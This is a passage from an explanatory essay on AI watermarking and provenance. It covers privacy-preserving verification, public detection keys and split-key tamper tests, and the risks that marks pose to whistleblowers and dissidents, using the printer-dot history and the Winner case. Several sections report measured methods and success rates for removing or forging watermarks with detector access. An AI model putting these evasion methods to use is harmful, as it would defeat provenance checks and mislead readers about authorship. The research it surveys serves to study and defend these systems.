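VOW, built by Luan and colleagues, would let a newspaper test a leaked memo without sending it to the AI provider, whose logs might identify the source. The provider first publishes a signed record that contains a public key and the exact rules of the test. The newspaper's software then combines each token in the memo with the two before it to form an input x.

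The software converts x into an element H(x) of a mathematical group, raises it to a random power r and sends H(x)^r, which looks random to the provider. The provider raises it to its secret key k and returns H(x)^(rk). The newspaper's software removes r, which leaves H(x)^k, and uses that value to compute whether the token is green. The newspaper never learns k. The provider also supplies one proof that it used the right k throughout, which the software checks against the published public key. The newspaper then counts the green tokens and calculates the result itself.

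The computation for a 500-token text took 62 milliseconds, excluding network delays. The two sides exchanged about 13.5 times the text's size in data, or roughly 40 kilobytes for a one-page memo. With a target false positive rate of one in 100,000, the detector found 99.4% of marked 200-token texts and wrongly flagged six in a million unmarked texts.

The provider still sees which account made the request, when, and how many inputs it sent, which roughly reveals the memo's length. It can refuse the request, but it cannot pass off a false result as genuine. The newspaper can keep a record that a court could later check against the memo without the provider's help. The court would still have to trust that the provider used the key only in its own models.

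VOW works only with watermarks of the green-red type, so Anthropic and Google could not add it to SynthID-Text as it stands. At the default strength, it also reduced the share of programming problems that a small model solved from 54.9% to 50.0%. The provider cannot see what people are testing, so it cannot recognise a forger by the content of the 450 questions and could only limit how many each account may ask. Like PVMark, VOW is a prototype, and no large provider has announced that it will use it.

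Publishing a commitment or a public key would also benefit users by letting outsiders partly test Anthropic's assurance that its mark does not identify anyone. If texts from many unrelated accounts all passed the test for one published key, those accounts would have to share it. A provider could still hide a second signal for each user in some of the words.

### A key that reveals little about any one text

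With PVMark, VOW and Huang's method, someone can still detect the mark in a single text. In *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, Han and Hashimoto (2026) weaken the mark so that even the key holder learns little from one text but can estimate how common AI writing is in a large collection.

One watermarking scheme labels each whole response green or red, rather than each word. It always keeps a green response and keeps a red one with probability e^(−ε), where a smaller ε gives more privacy. If it rejects a response, it writes a new one and repeats the process. At ε = 1, it keeps about 37% of red responses, so if half of unmarked responses are green, about 73% of marked ones will be.

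A green label is weak evidence that a student used the model. If a teacher thought beforehand that there was an even chance of this, a green label would raise it to only 59%. But the teacher's university could use the labels on 10,000 essays to estimate what share came from the model. If that share were 20%, about 54.6% of the essays would be green.

When Han and Hashimoto tested the estimates on real text, the typical error was about 11 percentage points with only 100 essays and ε = 2. At ε = 1, the software had to generate about 1.5 responses for each one it delivered, a substantial cost for a company that serves hundreds of millions of people.

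The protection applies to each text separately, so it weakens for someone who publishes a lot. At ε = 1, the evidence from a hundred unedited responses published under one pseudonym would typically favour AI use over human writing by tens of thousands to one. The key holder would still not know which account produced them.

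## Public and half-public detection keys

A provider could also publish a detection key and let people test texts on their own computers. With a symmetric key, this would let anyone forge the mark. Researchers have therefore tried to build watermarks with two keys, a private one for writing the mark and a public one that can only check it.

### Public detection and unforgeability

A watermark is publicly detectable if anyone can run the detector, and unforgeable if only the provider can make content that passes. Content Credentials have both properties, but taking a screenshot removes the credentials. In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) found no existing scheme that has both properties and survives ordinary changes to the content.

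Losing unforgeability would hurt honest users of the detector as well as the provider. Someone could put the mark on so much human writing that a positive result would no longer be evidence that a text is AI-generated.

### A signature written into the words

In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues hide a digital signature in the text a model generates. The model writes the first 16 characters as usual. The software then hashes them and signs the hash with the provider's private key, producing a 328-bit signature.

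Each of the next 328 blocks of 16 characters carries one bit of the signature. The model drafts a block and the software hashes it to a single bit. If the hash matches the next bit of the signature, the block stays in the report. Otherwise, the software discards it and the model drafts another. Each draft has about a 50% chance of matching, so a block takes about two drafts on average. The signature takes up 5,248 characters, a little over 1,000 tokens, and the model writes about twice that much to produce it.

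Before hiding the signature, the software scrambles it with another hash of the opening block so the bits look random. Without the public key, nobody can tell the marked text from the model's ordinary writing. GPT-4 Turbo rated the quality of 250 texts from each method, and the average scores for all methods, including unmarked text, fell between 27 and 40 out of 100.

To check the report, a reader's software hashes the opening block, then hashes each later block to recover the 328 bits. It unscrambles them and verifies the signature with the public key. If the signature's starting point is unknown, the software tries every possible one.

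### What the signature proves

A forger with the public key can compute every hash, so she could make her text encode any bits she liked. But she would need the private key to find the 328 bits that form a valid signature for her opening block. Fairoze and colleagues prove that anyone who could forge the watermark could also forge the digital signature, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible. An honest writer also has no realistic chance of producing a valid signature by accident, so the method avoids the false positives that occur when a detector compares a score with a threshold.

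The signature covers only the opening block, so a valid signature doesn't prove that the model wrote the rest of the passage. Fairoze and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that a text that passes shares at least one block with something the model wrote, and in their tests a block was 16 or 32 characters. This is weaker than their claim that a forgery would have to consist overwhelmingly of genuine text. They note that a provider could adapt the design to require a longer overlap.

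### Forced words and edited words

The method needs places where the model could have written something else. If the report says that the largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus, the next word will almost certainly be "Rex", so if "Rex" hashes to the wrong bit, redrafting produces "Rex" again.

Fairoze and colleagues deal with this by adding an error-correcting code, which lengthens the signature from 328 to 360 bits and lets the checker repair up to two wrong blocks. If one block in fifty were completely forced, about seven of the 360 would be, and three or four of those would have the wrong bit, which is more than the code can repair. Contracts and computer code could easily exceed the limit.

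Editing does more damage because each hash also covers the blocks before it, so changing one word near the start changes all the later hashes and makes about half of the later bits wrong. The checker is certain to find a signature only if a run of text twice the signature's length survives unchanged, because a shorter run might start halfway through one signature and end halfway through the next. In the settings tested, that run is 2,000 to 4,000 tokens long. Ordinary proofreading would erase the mark, and a one-page memo is too short to carry it.

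Cohen and colleagues note that their scheme for tracing many users becomes publicly detectable if it is built on this watermark. If the public key also revealed the account digits, anyone could see that two anonymous texts came from the same account, without asking the provider or knowing whose account it was.

### Signatures that accept near copies

In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) replace the ordinary signature with one that also accepts slightly altered text. For each block of text, the software computes a hash that can show whether another block is nearly the same. It signs the hash and hides both the hash and the signature in the following block. The checker recovers them, verifies the signature and compares the hash with the block it describes.

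A text passes only if all its blocks except the last are close to consecutive blocks of something the model wrote. This fixes the weakness of signing only the opening. The proof covers substitutions, which change the wording but not the length. An inserted sentence would misalign the later blocks. The public-key version also tolerates fewer changes than the secret-key version.

Lin and colleagues add a feature called recoverability, which returns the original passage as well as a positive result. They suggest that an instructor could recover the AI text a student had roughly copied and judge whether the student had used AI in a permitted way. With a public key, other people could recover text too. If a patient had a chatbot draft a forum post and changed the name of her clinic before publishing it, any reader with the key might be able to recover the real name.

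### Why robust public marks are hard for images

Fairoze and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, start their image study with a simple publicly detectable mark. It hides a signature of the picture in the lowest-order bit of each colour value. No value changes by more than one step out of 255, so the picture looks the same, but almost any later edit to it destroys the signature.

Their more robust design uses an image-matching model, which turns a picture into a list of numbers (an embedding) that stays similar when someone crops or compresses the picture. The provider signs the embedding, then hides the embedding and signature in a conventional image watermark. The checker reads both, verifies the signature and compares the signed embedding with that of the picture being checked. If the two are far apart, someone has moved the mark to a different picture.

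Fairoze and colleagues prove that this design works if the matching model cannot be fooled. But anyone must be able to run the detector, so the matching model has to be public, and an attacker can study it. They tested existing models on pairs of pictures, some of which were altered copies of each other. SSCD, a leading model, scored 0.986 on a scale where 1 means it always rates a copy as more similar than an unrelated picture and 0.5 is guessing. After an attacker changed each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255, it scored 0.057, so it nearly always rated the unrelated picture as more similar.

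Apple ran into the same problem in 2021, when it put NeuralHash, an image-matching model, on users' devices to help find known child abuse images without Apple seeing people's photographs. Once the model was on devices, researchers soon found ways to make it match unrelated pictures. Fairoze and colleagues found that better models resisted attack somewhat better. None they tested was good enough, though future ones may be.

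The limited capacity of watermarks is a smaller obstacle. A standard short signature takes 384 bits, while TrustMark, a publicly available image watermark, holds at most about 200. The provider could store the signature and embedding in an online database and hide only a reference to them in the picture. The checker would then lose some privacy, because whoever ran the database could record each lookup.

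### Votes for a registered number

Fu and colleagues designed DHMark, a public mark for text, to survive editing. The provider picks a random 32-bit number for each response, signs it and publishes the signed record in a registry. The text needs only a detectable bias towards that number, so it doesn't have to contain the signature.

The software expands the 32 bits into 96 new bits, each recording whether the sum of three chosen original bits is odd. Every candidate word counts as a vote on the value of one new bit, and the software favors words that vote for the correct value. A 2,000-token text contains about 21 votes on each new bit, so the majority is usually right even if edits have corrupted some votes. The checker compares the 96 majorities with each record in the registry.

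In tests on 30 prompts with 2,000-token responses, the detector found the mark in every unedited text. It missed at most one of the 30 after each of eight kinds of change, including random replacement of 10% of the tokens. The tests did not include complete rewording by another model. With 500-token responses, the detection rate fell to 80% in the worst case.

The detector also rejected all the ordinary text, but that result is hard to interpret. Fu and colleagues say that unmarked text should agree with any given record on about half the questions. The default setting requires 50% agreement, so roughly half the unmarked texts should have passed, and nearly all should have passed at a setting of 30%. None passed at either setting, so the prototype must apply some condition beyond the score they describe.

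The public part is also unfinished, because the prototype uses a placeholder for the step in which an outsider reads each word's vote. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that if anyone could compute the votes, an adversary could imitate the mark for a number already in the registry. The signature would stop people from registering new numbers, but it wouldn't show that the provider's model wrote the text.

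DHMark is worse for privacy than a mark that can only be detected as present or absent. Each response has its own published record, so a match works like a serial number. The record holds no name, but a provider that kept track of which account received which number could trace the text to the account. Checking also requires a "public context" tied to the prompt, the model and its settings. A newspaper with an anonymous memo would not have the prompt, so it would have to get this context from the provider.

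### What an open detector gives an attacker

A provider could instead publish the key to one of today's statistical watermarks and accept some forgery and removal. The amount was mostly guesswork until October 2026, when Milis and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Maryland, measured it using 1,000 questions from the forum-based ELI5 collection. They tested removal by attacking answers written by the model Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 360 tokens, and forgery by attacking human answers to similar questions.

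The experiment compared attackers who had no detector, a detector that answers yes or no, or one that scores every word. The detector's false positive rate was one in 1,000. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against a Gumbel-max watermark with one key.

| Attack | No detector | Yes/no answer | Word-level scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by editing 10% of words | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
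| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forgery by editing 10% of words | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

Rephrasing removed the mark 11 percentage points more often when the attacker had a yes-or-no detector. The attacker can also stop as soon as the detector's answer changes, which keeps more of the original wording. Access matters much more for forgery, which almost never worked without word-level scores. With those scores, forgery worked about one time in five by rephrasing and more than half the time by editing. KGW was easier to forge by rephrasing, with a forgery rate of 78.6%.

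An exact probability for the whole text helps an attacker almost as much as word-level scores do, though the attack takes more queries. Milis and colleagues conclude that a provider should not release a fully open detector, but a yes-or-no service with a query limit would add little risk.

A service that returns only yes or no has to receive the text, so it does not let people check privately. Software on a reader's own computer would keep the text private, but it has to calculate the word-level scores, which gives anyone who has it the most dangerous kind of access. To allow private checks safely, the provider would need some way to publish a working key without giving away the whole watermark.

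### Splitting the key

TextSeal, Meta's variant of Gumbel-max, already picks one of two keys with equal probability for each word. Milis and colleagues propose publishing one key and keeping the other private. The public detector calculates a score S_pub from the public key. The provider also calculates S_priv from the private key and uses both scores to reach its own verdict.

Someone who uses the public key to forge or remove the mark changes the public score much more than the private one. The provider can look for this with one subtraction:

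T = S_pub − S_priv

In untouched text, T should be close to zero, because each word was equally likely to come from either key. Forgery raises T, and removal lowers it.

Here is an invented example of eight words from a human letter to which someone has added the public half of the mark.

| Word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public score | 2.8 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 19 |
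| Private score | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 8 |
| Difference | +2 | +1 | +3 | +1 | +2 | −1 | +2 | +1 | +11 |

Eight unmarked words should score about 8 under either key, so the private score looks ordinary and the public one looks high. T is 11. The provider uses a sign-flip test to check whether that could be chance. If nobody had tampered with the letter, each word's two scores would have been just as likely to come out swapped, which would reverse the sign of their difference. Eight words allow 2^8, or 256, patterns of plus and minus signs.

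The provider counts the sign patterns that give a total of 11 or more. The total is 13 when every sign is positive, and 11 when the only negative difference has size 1. Four of the differences have size 1, so five of the 256 patterns qualify, a chance of about 2%. If the signs had been more mixed, say +2, −1, −3, +1, +2, −1, −2, +1, T would have been −1, and more than half of the patterns would have given at least that total.

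A 2% result is suspicious but falls far short of the one-in-1,000 standard that Milis and colleagues use. An eight-word text can never meet that standard, because even the most extreme pattern has a 1/256 chance. A text of several hundred words has too many patterns to list, so Milis and colleagues draw 50,000 at random, which takes about a quarter of a second.

The provider tests the combined score first. If it finds the watermark, it checks whether T is high enough to suggest forgery. If it doesn't find the watermark, it checks whether T is low enough to suggest removal. Swapping a word's two scores leaves their sum unchanged, so the first result does not distort the second test.

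### How often the split exposes tampering

The table gives results for attackers who could see the public key's score for every word. The fourth column covers only the attacks that evaded the combined score, and the last column shows how many evaded both tests.

| Attack | Fools the public detector | Fools the combined score | Exposed by T | Escapes both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 100% | 100% | 36.6% | 63.4% |
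| Removal, 10% of words edited | 99.8% | 79.3% | 59.1% | 32.4% |
| Removal, 20% of words edited | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 20.8% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Forgery, 10% of words edited | 56.3% | 22.8% | 19.3% | 18.4% |
| Forgery, 20% of words edited | 99.3% | 84.9% | 77.9% | 18.8% |

Removing a mark often works better without the public key. Rephrasing without any detector escaped both tests 81.7% of the time, more often than rephrasing guided by the public key. When 20% of the words were edited, random edits succeeded 26.9% of the time and edits guided by the key only 2.9%, because using the key leaves the two halves out of balance. But when only 10% of the words were edited, the key raised the success rate from 6.7% to 32.4%.

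Forgery goes from almost never succeeding to succeeding nearly one time in five. An attacker who knows about T can do better by not pushing the public score too far. With this approach, the best forgeries by editing escaped both tests 44.7% of the time, and removal by rephrasing escaped 98.7% of the time. T therefore helps deter careless forgers but is only a weak deterrent to careful ones.

Some tampering affects both halves equally, so it leaves no imbalance to detect. When an attacker used only a yes-or-no public detector to decide when to stop editing, T never exposed the tampering. The combined score was the only defence, and it usually worked. With up to 20% of the words edited, 72.6% of these attempts fooled the public detector and 4.3% fooled the provider. Attackers who learn a watermark's rules from a large collection of marked text also leave no imbalance. They could forge most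 texts when each score depended on two preceding tokens, but at most 3% when it depended on three.

Milis and colleagues got similar results when they split the keys of KGW and SynthID-Text, so the idea could apply to the method that Anthropic and Google use. Splitting the key worked unevenly across languages. When the attacker used the public key to edit 20% of the words, 1.4% of removals escaped both tests in English and 63.9% in Hindi, where the model's mark was much weaker to begin with. Each language had at most 72 texts, so these figures are rough.

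Publishing half the key also gives the public a weaker detector than the provider has. The public half missed 9.0% of untouched marked texts of about 360 tokens, while both halves together missed 1.7%. On only the first 100 tokens, the public half caught 24.6% of the texts and both halves caught 57.7%.

The tampering test creates a new way to accuse someone wrongly. A writer who never used AI can fail if, by chance, either the combined score is high or T is low. If each test wrongly flags one in 1,000 essays written without AI, a university that checked 10,000 such essays would flag about ten as AI-written and another ten as AI-written and then disguised. The second accusation is worse because it alleges deliberate cheating. Only the provider can run the tampering test, so the student could not repeat it.

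The public is also the group most easily fooled. In the attacks that edited 20% of the words, forged texts passed the public detector 99.3% of the time, so a reader who relied on it would believe that the provider's model had written them. The provider could correct many of these mistakes, but only if someone asked it to check the text.

### Checking without asking the provider

A newspaper with the public half of the key could test a leaked memo on an offline computer. The provider would not receive the text, learn who was checking or be able to refuse the check. Fairoze and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to know whether AI wrote a summary of their medical record without showing the summary to anyone.

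A public detection key would help an accused person just as much. A student whose essay tested positive could check her older essays herself, and her lawyer could hire an expert to repeat the test without the provider's permission.

Milis and colleagues add that other platforms could build the public half into their own tools. Email recipients could then check whether a personal AI agent had written a message. They argue that most of this text will reach readers unaltered, so the detector would be useful even though determined people can evade it.

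Publishing half a key would not settle whether the provider tracks its users, since it could still give each account a different private half.

### Scanning without asking the provider

If a newspaper can run a detector offline, an employer can too. A company could test every email its staff had ever sent, a school every essay in its archive, and a state every public post or seized message. I know of no study that measures how institutions would use such a key, so what follows is reasoning from how the detectors work.

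The company already knows who sent each email and the school knows whose essay it has, so detecting the mark gives them information about a named person even if the mark carries no account number. Assurances that the mark contains no user data would be true but would not help the senders or students.

Scanning would take little computing power. Milis and colleagues needed 44 milliseconds of processor time to score a text, so one processor could test a million emails in about 12 hours. A state could test a billion posts a day with about 500 processors.

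The results would be less reliable than they looked. If a model wrote 5,000 of a million 100-token emails, the public half of the key would detect about 1,230 of them. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, it would also flag about 995 emails written by people, so nearly half of the flagged emails would come from staff who had written them themselves. A provider running its own detection service could require longer texts or a stricter threshold, but once the key is public, the employer chooses the text length and threshold.

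An employer that already scans emails with a style classifier could falsely accuse fewer people of using AI by switching to a watermark test. The switch would also give managers more confidence in their scans and perhaps a reason to scan more.

Limits on scanning conflict with the freedom to check privately, because someone has to count queries to limit them. VOW partly resolves this conflict by hiding the text but not the account from the provider, so the provider can still cap each account's checks.

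A published key works on everything the provider marked with it, including text people wrote before they knew anyone could test it. A provider could reduce this harm by starting a new key on the day it announced the change and publishing only that one. Users would then know in advance that anyone might test their new text.

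## Whistleblowers and dissidents

The closest precedent for AI provenance marks is the pattern of tiny yellow dots that many colour laser printers have hidden on every page since the 1990s. The pattern identifies the printer, so a hidden mark made for another purpose can reveal information about a confidential source.

### The yellow dots

The dots are less than a millimetre across and almost invisible in white light. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, announced that it had decoded them on one line of Xerox printers. A team of five had worked out the pattern from sample pages that supporters sent in. Until then, according to EFF, nobody outside the system knew what the dots encoded.

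EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows that repeats across the page. The top row and the left column only help readers catch mistakes. The other columns hold numbers that give the date, the time and the printer's serial number. The serial number 654321 takes up three columns, for 65, 43 and 21. The other rows stand for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the printer writes 43 as dots in the rows for 32, 8, 2 and 1. Every column must contain an odd number of dots, so the printer adds a fifth dot in the top row. Anyone who counts an even number has misread the column.

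Reading printer tracking dots takes a blue light, a magnifying glass and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's (EFF) free program. No secret key protects the dots, so once EFF had published the code, anyone could read them on pages printed years earlier.

Police originally needed the manufacturers' help to identify the copier that had printed a suspect banknote. *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based on government documents, traces the system to central banks that feared colour copiers would let the public print banknotes. The manufacturers agreed to a "voluntary arrangement", which seems to have started in 1993. A police officer scanned the note, software identified the company that had made the machine, and that company identified the individual copier. By 1998 some 23 countries were receiving the software. An investigator with a marked text would follow the same two steps today,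 from the mark to the AI provider and from the provider's records to the account.

By 2007 Europol, the EU's police agency, was handling more tracing requests about documents than about forged euros. Those documents presumably included forged passports and certificates, so this doesn't show that the police were hunting leakers. But a code designed to trace forged banknotes worked on any colour page, and the police used it on other documents without any public debate.

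### The Reality Winner case

In May 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), mailed The Intercept a secret report on Russian attempts to hack American voting systems. The FBI did not mention the printer's yellow tracking dots in its sworn account of how investigators found her, although people often blame the dots for her arrest.

In *Application for a Search Warrant*, Garrick (2017), the FBI agent on the case, described how the NSA traced the leak to Winner. On May 24 a reporter sent photographs of the pages to a government contractor he knew, asked whether they were genuine, and mentioned that the envelope had an Augusta, Georgia, postmark. On May 30 the news outlet gave the NSA a copy. The pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. The NSA's audit found that six people had printed the report. The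 agency then examined their desk computers and found that only Winner had exchanged emails with the outlet.

Winner's emails had nothing to do with the leak. She had written from a personal address in late March, nearly six weeks before she printed the report, apparently to ask for transcripts of a podcast. The print records reduced the suspects to six, and the podcast request singled her out. She also lived in Augusta. Garrick (2017) swore in *Criminal Complaint* that she admitted the leak when he spoke to her at home on June 3.

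The printer's tracking dots could have helped identify Winner. Errata Security (2017), a security blog, showed how to read them in the scan that The Intercept published. They gave the printer's serial number and a time of 6:20 on May 9, the day Winner printed the report. The blog pointed out that the NSA logs its print jobs and could have used the serial number and time to find out who printed it.

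It is unknown whether the printer's tracking dots helped the FBI identify Winner. The Intercept published the scan on June 5, two days after she confessed, so the published version cannot have led the FBI to her. But the NSA already had its own copy, and the dots may have been legible there. EFF thought it quite possible that the dots played no role. Both affidavits state that they omit some of what the agent knew. The NSA could also use its own print records to identify the six people who had printed the document, so the dots could at most have shown which of the six copies had leaked.

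The Intercept's handling mattered because it gave the NSA the pages to examine. The Intercept admitted in *First Look to Support Defense of Reality Winner in Espionage Act Prosecution* (2017) that its practices "fell short" of its own standards for protecting anonymous sources.

A newspaper can remove printer tracking dots by retyping a document before showing it to anyone, but retyping would not remove a text watermark. Paraphrasing the document or quoting only a sentence or two would be safer.

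### One letter and 400 staff

Suppose a hospital has 400 staff, and one of them uses Claude to write an anonymous letter to a newspaper about falsified infection records. The newspaper sends the hospital a copy for comment, and the hospital wants to know who wrote it.

The hospital first needs access to a detector. Anthropic gives some business customers access so that they can check their own Claude outputs. A hospital with that access could also submit the letter, even if Anthropic did not intend this, because nothing in the text shows whose account produced it.

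Suppose an anonymous report could have come from any of an organization's 400 staff, 12 of whom use Claude. If the detector finds Anthropic's watermark in the report, the number of possible authors falls from 400 to 12, and each Claude user's chance of being the author rises from 0.25% to 8.3%. That probability is far too low to justify accusing anyone, but a manager could interview all 12 people in a day.

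The calculation assumes that the detector makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that it catches 95% of marked letters and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones, and that each of the 12 Claude users had a 50% chance of using Claude for such a letter. Each of the 12 then has a weight of 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, or 5.7 in total. Each of the other 388 has a weight of 0.01, or 3.88 in total. The chance that the author is one of the 12 is 5.7 / (5.7 + 3.88), or about 60%. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would be about 94%.

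It also assumes that the hospital knows who uses Claude. The hospital can see the accounts it pays for and perhaps the websites staff visit on its network, but not what they do on their phones at home. If the hospital's list has 12 people and another 60 use Claude privately, the real anonymity set is 72, and the chance that the author is on the list is only one in six. The mark would then direct suspicion at 12 people who are probably all innocent.

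Other evidence can make a weak clue much stronger. Suppose the author is one of 20 people who had access to the infection records, and is also on the list of Claude users. If the two lists are otherwise unrelated, there is about a 58% chance that none of the other 19 people is on the list of Claude users. The Winner investigation similarly combined a list of six people with an email that meant nothing on its own.

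### A personal key, or the logs

If every account had its own key and the detector reported which account matched, the hospital could skip these inferences. It would test the letter against only 12 accounts. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000 for each key, an unmarked letter would have about a 1.2% chance of wrongly matching one of them. A text with the average score used in earlier sections would need about 125 tokens, or a little under 100 words, for an even chance of a match. A search of a million accounts would need about 420 tokens. An employer that already has a short list of suspects can therefore identify the author from a much shorter text.

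For now this danger is hypothetical. The hospital would need the provider to say which key belongs to whom, but Anthropic says its watermark cannot be traced to a person, and none of the three large providers says it offers to match keys to people.

The logs are a real danger, but how much of one depends on which account the employee used. If the hospital pays for the account, it may have its own copy of the chat and would not need the watermark. If she used her own account, the hospital could hardly get the records without naming the account, which it cannot do. The police could go further, but only if the law treated the letter as a crime and the provider still had the chat.

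An employer can also search for a leaker without a provenance mark. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI's security team gives published stories to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents, Slack messages and emails. The system finds files containing the leaked information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. At the hospital, this kind of search would produce the list of 20 people with access to the records, and it would work equally well on a handwritten letter.

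### A dissident and a government

A government starts with far more suspects than an employer but has more power over providers. Suppose a country has five million adults, 100,000 of whom use Claude, and one of them publishes an anonymous essay accusing the president of corruption. The table shows what the government could learn.

| Government's access | One key for all users | A key for each user |
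|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing from the mark | Usually nothing |
| Approved user of the detector | The author is probably one of 100,000 | Which texts share an author, if the detector reports which key matched |
| Power to compel the provider | The account, if the provider still has the chat | The account, even after the chat is gone, if the provider kept its list of keys |

If all users share one key, the government would learn very little from approved access alone. That access would become useful if the police already suspected 30 activists and knew that three of them used Claude. It could also be dangerous in a country that blocks Claude and records who gets around the block, because the mark would narrow the suspects to those people.

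The provider's policy determines whether the government gets this access. Anthropic's support page ties eligibility to its commitments under the EU code of practice but does not list the countries whose police qualify. A government that Anthropic turned down could ask a friendly newspaper or university to apply instead.

If a provider marks each user's text with a separate key, police with approved access to the detector could identify an anonymous author without asking the provider which key belongs to which user. If the detector reported that two anonymous essays matched the same key, the police would know that one account had produced both. If a dissident had also used that account to write a signed letter to the tax office, a third match would give the police her name. Whether this is possible depends on how the provider designed the mark and what its detector reports.

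A government that can compel the provider to hand over a stored chat needs the mark only to learn which provider to ask, as with the threat to the mayor. The author's safety then depends on the law that governs the provider and on its deletion policy. If the chat has been deleted, a list of each user's separate key matters more, because the provider could use it to match the text to its author years later, for a government that nobody expected when the essay appeared. A law could also order a provider to start giving each user a separate key.

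Whether the author's text carries a watermark depends more on which service she uses than on where she lives. Outside the EU, ChatGPT would not watermark her text by default, but Claude would. A duty that the EU created for its own residents therefore also affects people in countries whose courts protect them much less.

### What rights groups argue

Access Now's *Watermarking & generative AI*, a summary of a discussion paper by the digital rights group, argues that nobody should have to reveal personal information to third parties in order to use generative AI. It warns that marks identifying the user could help authorities find dissidents and expose whistleblowers. It calls marks that identify only the model "somewhat less dangerous". The hospital example supports that ranking, since the letter leaves 12 suspects if its mark identifies only the model and a single suspect if it identifies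 the user.

Access Now wants users to choose whether their content carries a mark and, if it does, whether the mark identifies the model or the person. It opposes making marks a legal or default obligation for users. EU law now requires providers to mark their output, and Anthropic does not let users opt out. An opt-out would protect the hospital employee well, because the hospital would have no mark to detect. However, someone inventing a leak would opt out too, so the only marked text would come from people who were careless or had no reason to hide their use of AI.

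Techdirt argues that compulsory marking makes identity requirements so easy to add that they are almost inevitable. The history of printer dots partly supports this, because the police extended the system beyond its original purpose. But the dots contained the printer's serial number from the start. The published SynthID-Text method contains nothing comparable, so a government that wanted to use it to identify users would have to order a change, though giving users separate keys could be a small one.

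EFF instead concludes from the printers that companies should disclose how government requests have affected the design of their products. The EU's marking duty is public, unlike the secret printer agreements, but providers' use of their keys is still hidden, so EFF's demand applies most directly to the keys.

Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026), in *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, report that some news organisations deliberately send photographers into hostile environments with cameras that lack C2PA, for fear that someone could use the metadata to track them. This is firmer evidence that the risk of tracking affects how people work than WITNESS's fictional scenarios are, though it does not show that anyone has come to harm. The practice also leaves some of the riskiest reporting without proof of its origin.

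As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of an AI provenance mark exposing a whistleblower, a journalist's source or a dissident. This is only modest reassurance, because Anthropic and OpenAI began marking text on a large scale only a few months ago, and an investigator who used a mark might never say so. The affidavits in the Winner case openly left out some information.

### Hiding a writer's style

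Even if an anonymous writer avoids AI, her own style can still identify her. SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 identified the journalist Kelsey Piper from a short passage of an unpublished political column, although she was logged out and using her browser's incognito mode.

Piper has published a lot under her own name, so her writing is unusually easy to recognise. A hospital nurse has not, but her employer may have years of her emails and could ask a model to compare the letter with the writing of all 400 staff. It is unclear how often that would work on ordinary employees. If it did, a letter in the nurse's own words could leave her as the only suspect, while one in Claude's words would leave at least 12.

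Reducing the risk from the whistleblower's writing style increases the risk from the watermark. If Claude rewrites the whole letter, it removes most of her style but leaves a strong watermark. If it corrects only the grammar, the watermark may be too weak to detect, but the letter still sounds like her. She could avoid most of both risks by rewriting the letter with an open model on her own computer, which usually adds no watermark and sends nothing to a provider, but few people under pressure at work would know how to do that. Even then, the letter could identify her if it contains a detail that only a few people knew.

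### Catching fake leaks

Marks can also protect newspapers, and indirectly real whistleblowers, from people who invent leaks. In January 2026 a Reddit user who claimed to be a software engineer accused an unnamed food delivery company of giving its drivers a "desperation score" so it could offer lower pay to the drivers who most needed work. The post got 86,000 upvotes.

Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how the journalist Casey Newton investigated the hoax. The supposed engineer behind it sent him a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name hidden, and then an 18-page technical document that fooled Newton at first. Newton uploaded the badge to Gemini, which found Google's SynthID watermark and reported that Google AI had edited or generated most or all of the image. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source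 ended the conversation.

Style classifiers gave less clear results on the original post. Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam* summarises a test by The Verge in which five of eight AI tools rated the text as likely AI-generated, two rated it as human-written and one was inconclusive. The badge's mark was firmer evidence and did not reveal who the hoaxer was, so a mark that identifies only the model was enough for this purpose.

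But the check could mislead a reporter about a genuine source. Gemini's wording covered images that Google AI had edited as well as those it had generated. A real employee who used Gemini to remove her name from a real badge might get a similar result, and a reporter in a hurry might drop her as a source. A reporter might also dismiss the hospital letter, because a watermark cannot show whether Claude invented the accusations or only wrote them up. The hospital could also tell the press that the letter was "AI-generated", which would be true but irrelevant to the infection records. Besides checking the watermark, Newton showed the document to a former engineer at a ride-hailing company, who pointed out mistakes in it.

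Marks are less useful against a government's propaganda, because a state can use a model that adds no mark. They can still expose careless fakes. In July 2026 an invisible watermark exposed a fake photograph of the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support, according to Schellmann and Kshirsagar. When McConnell's office released a genuine photograph a few days later, no forensic tool could prove that it was real.

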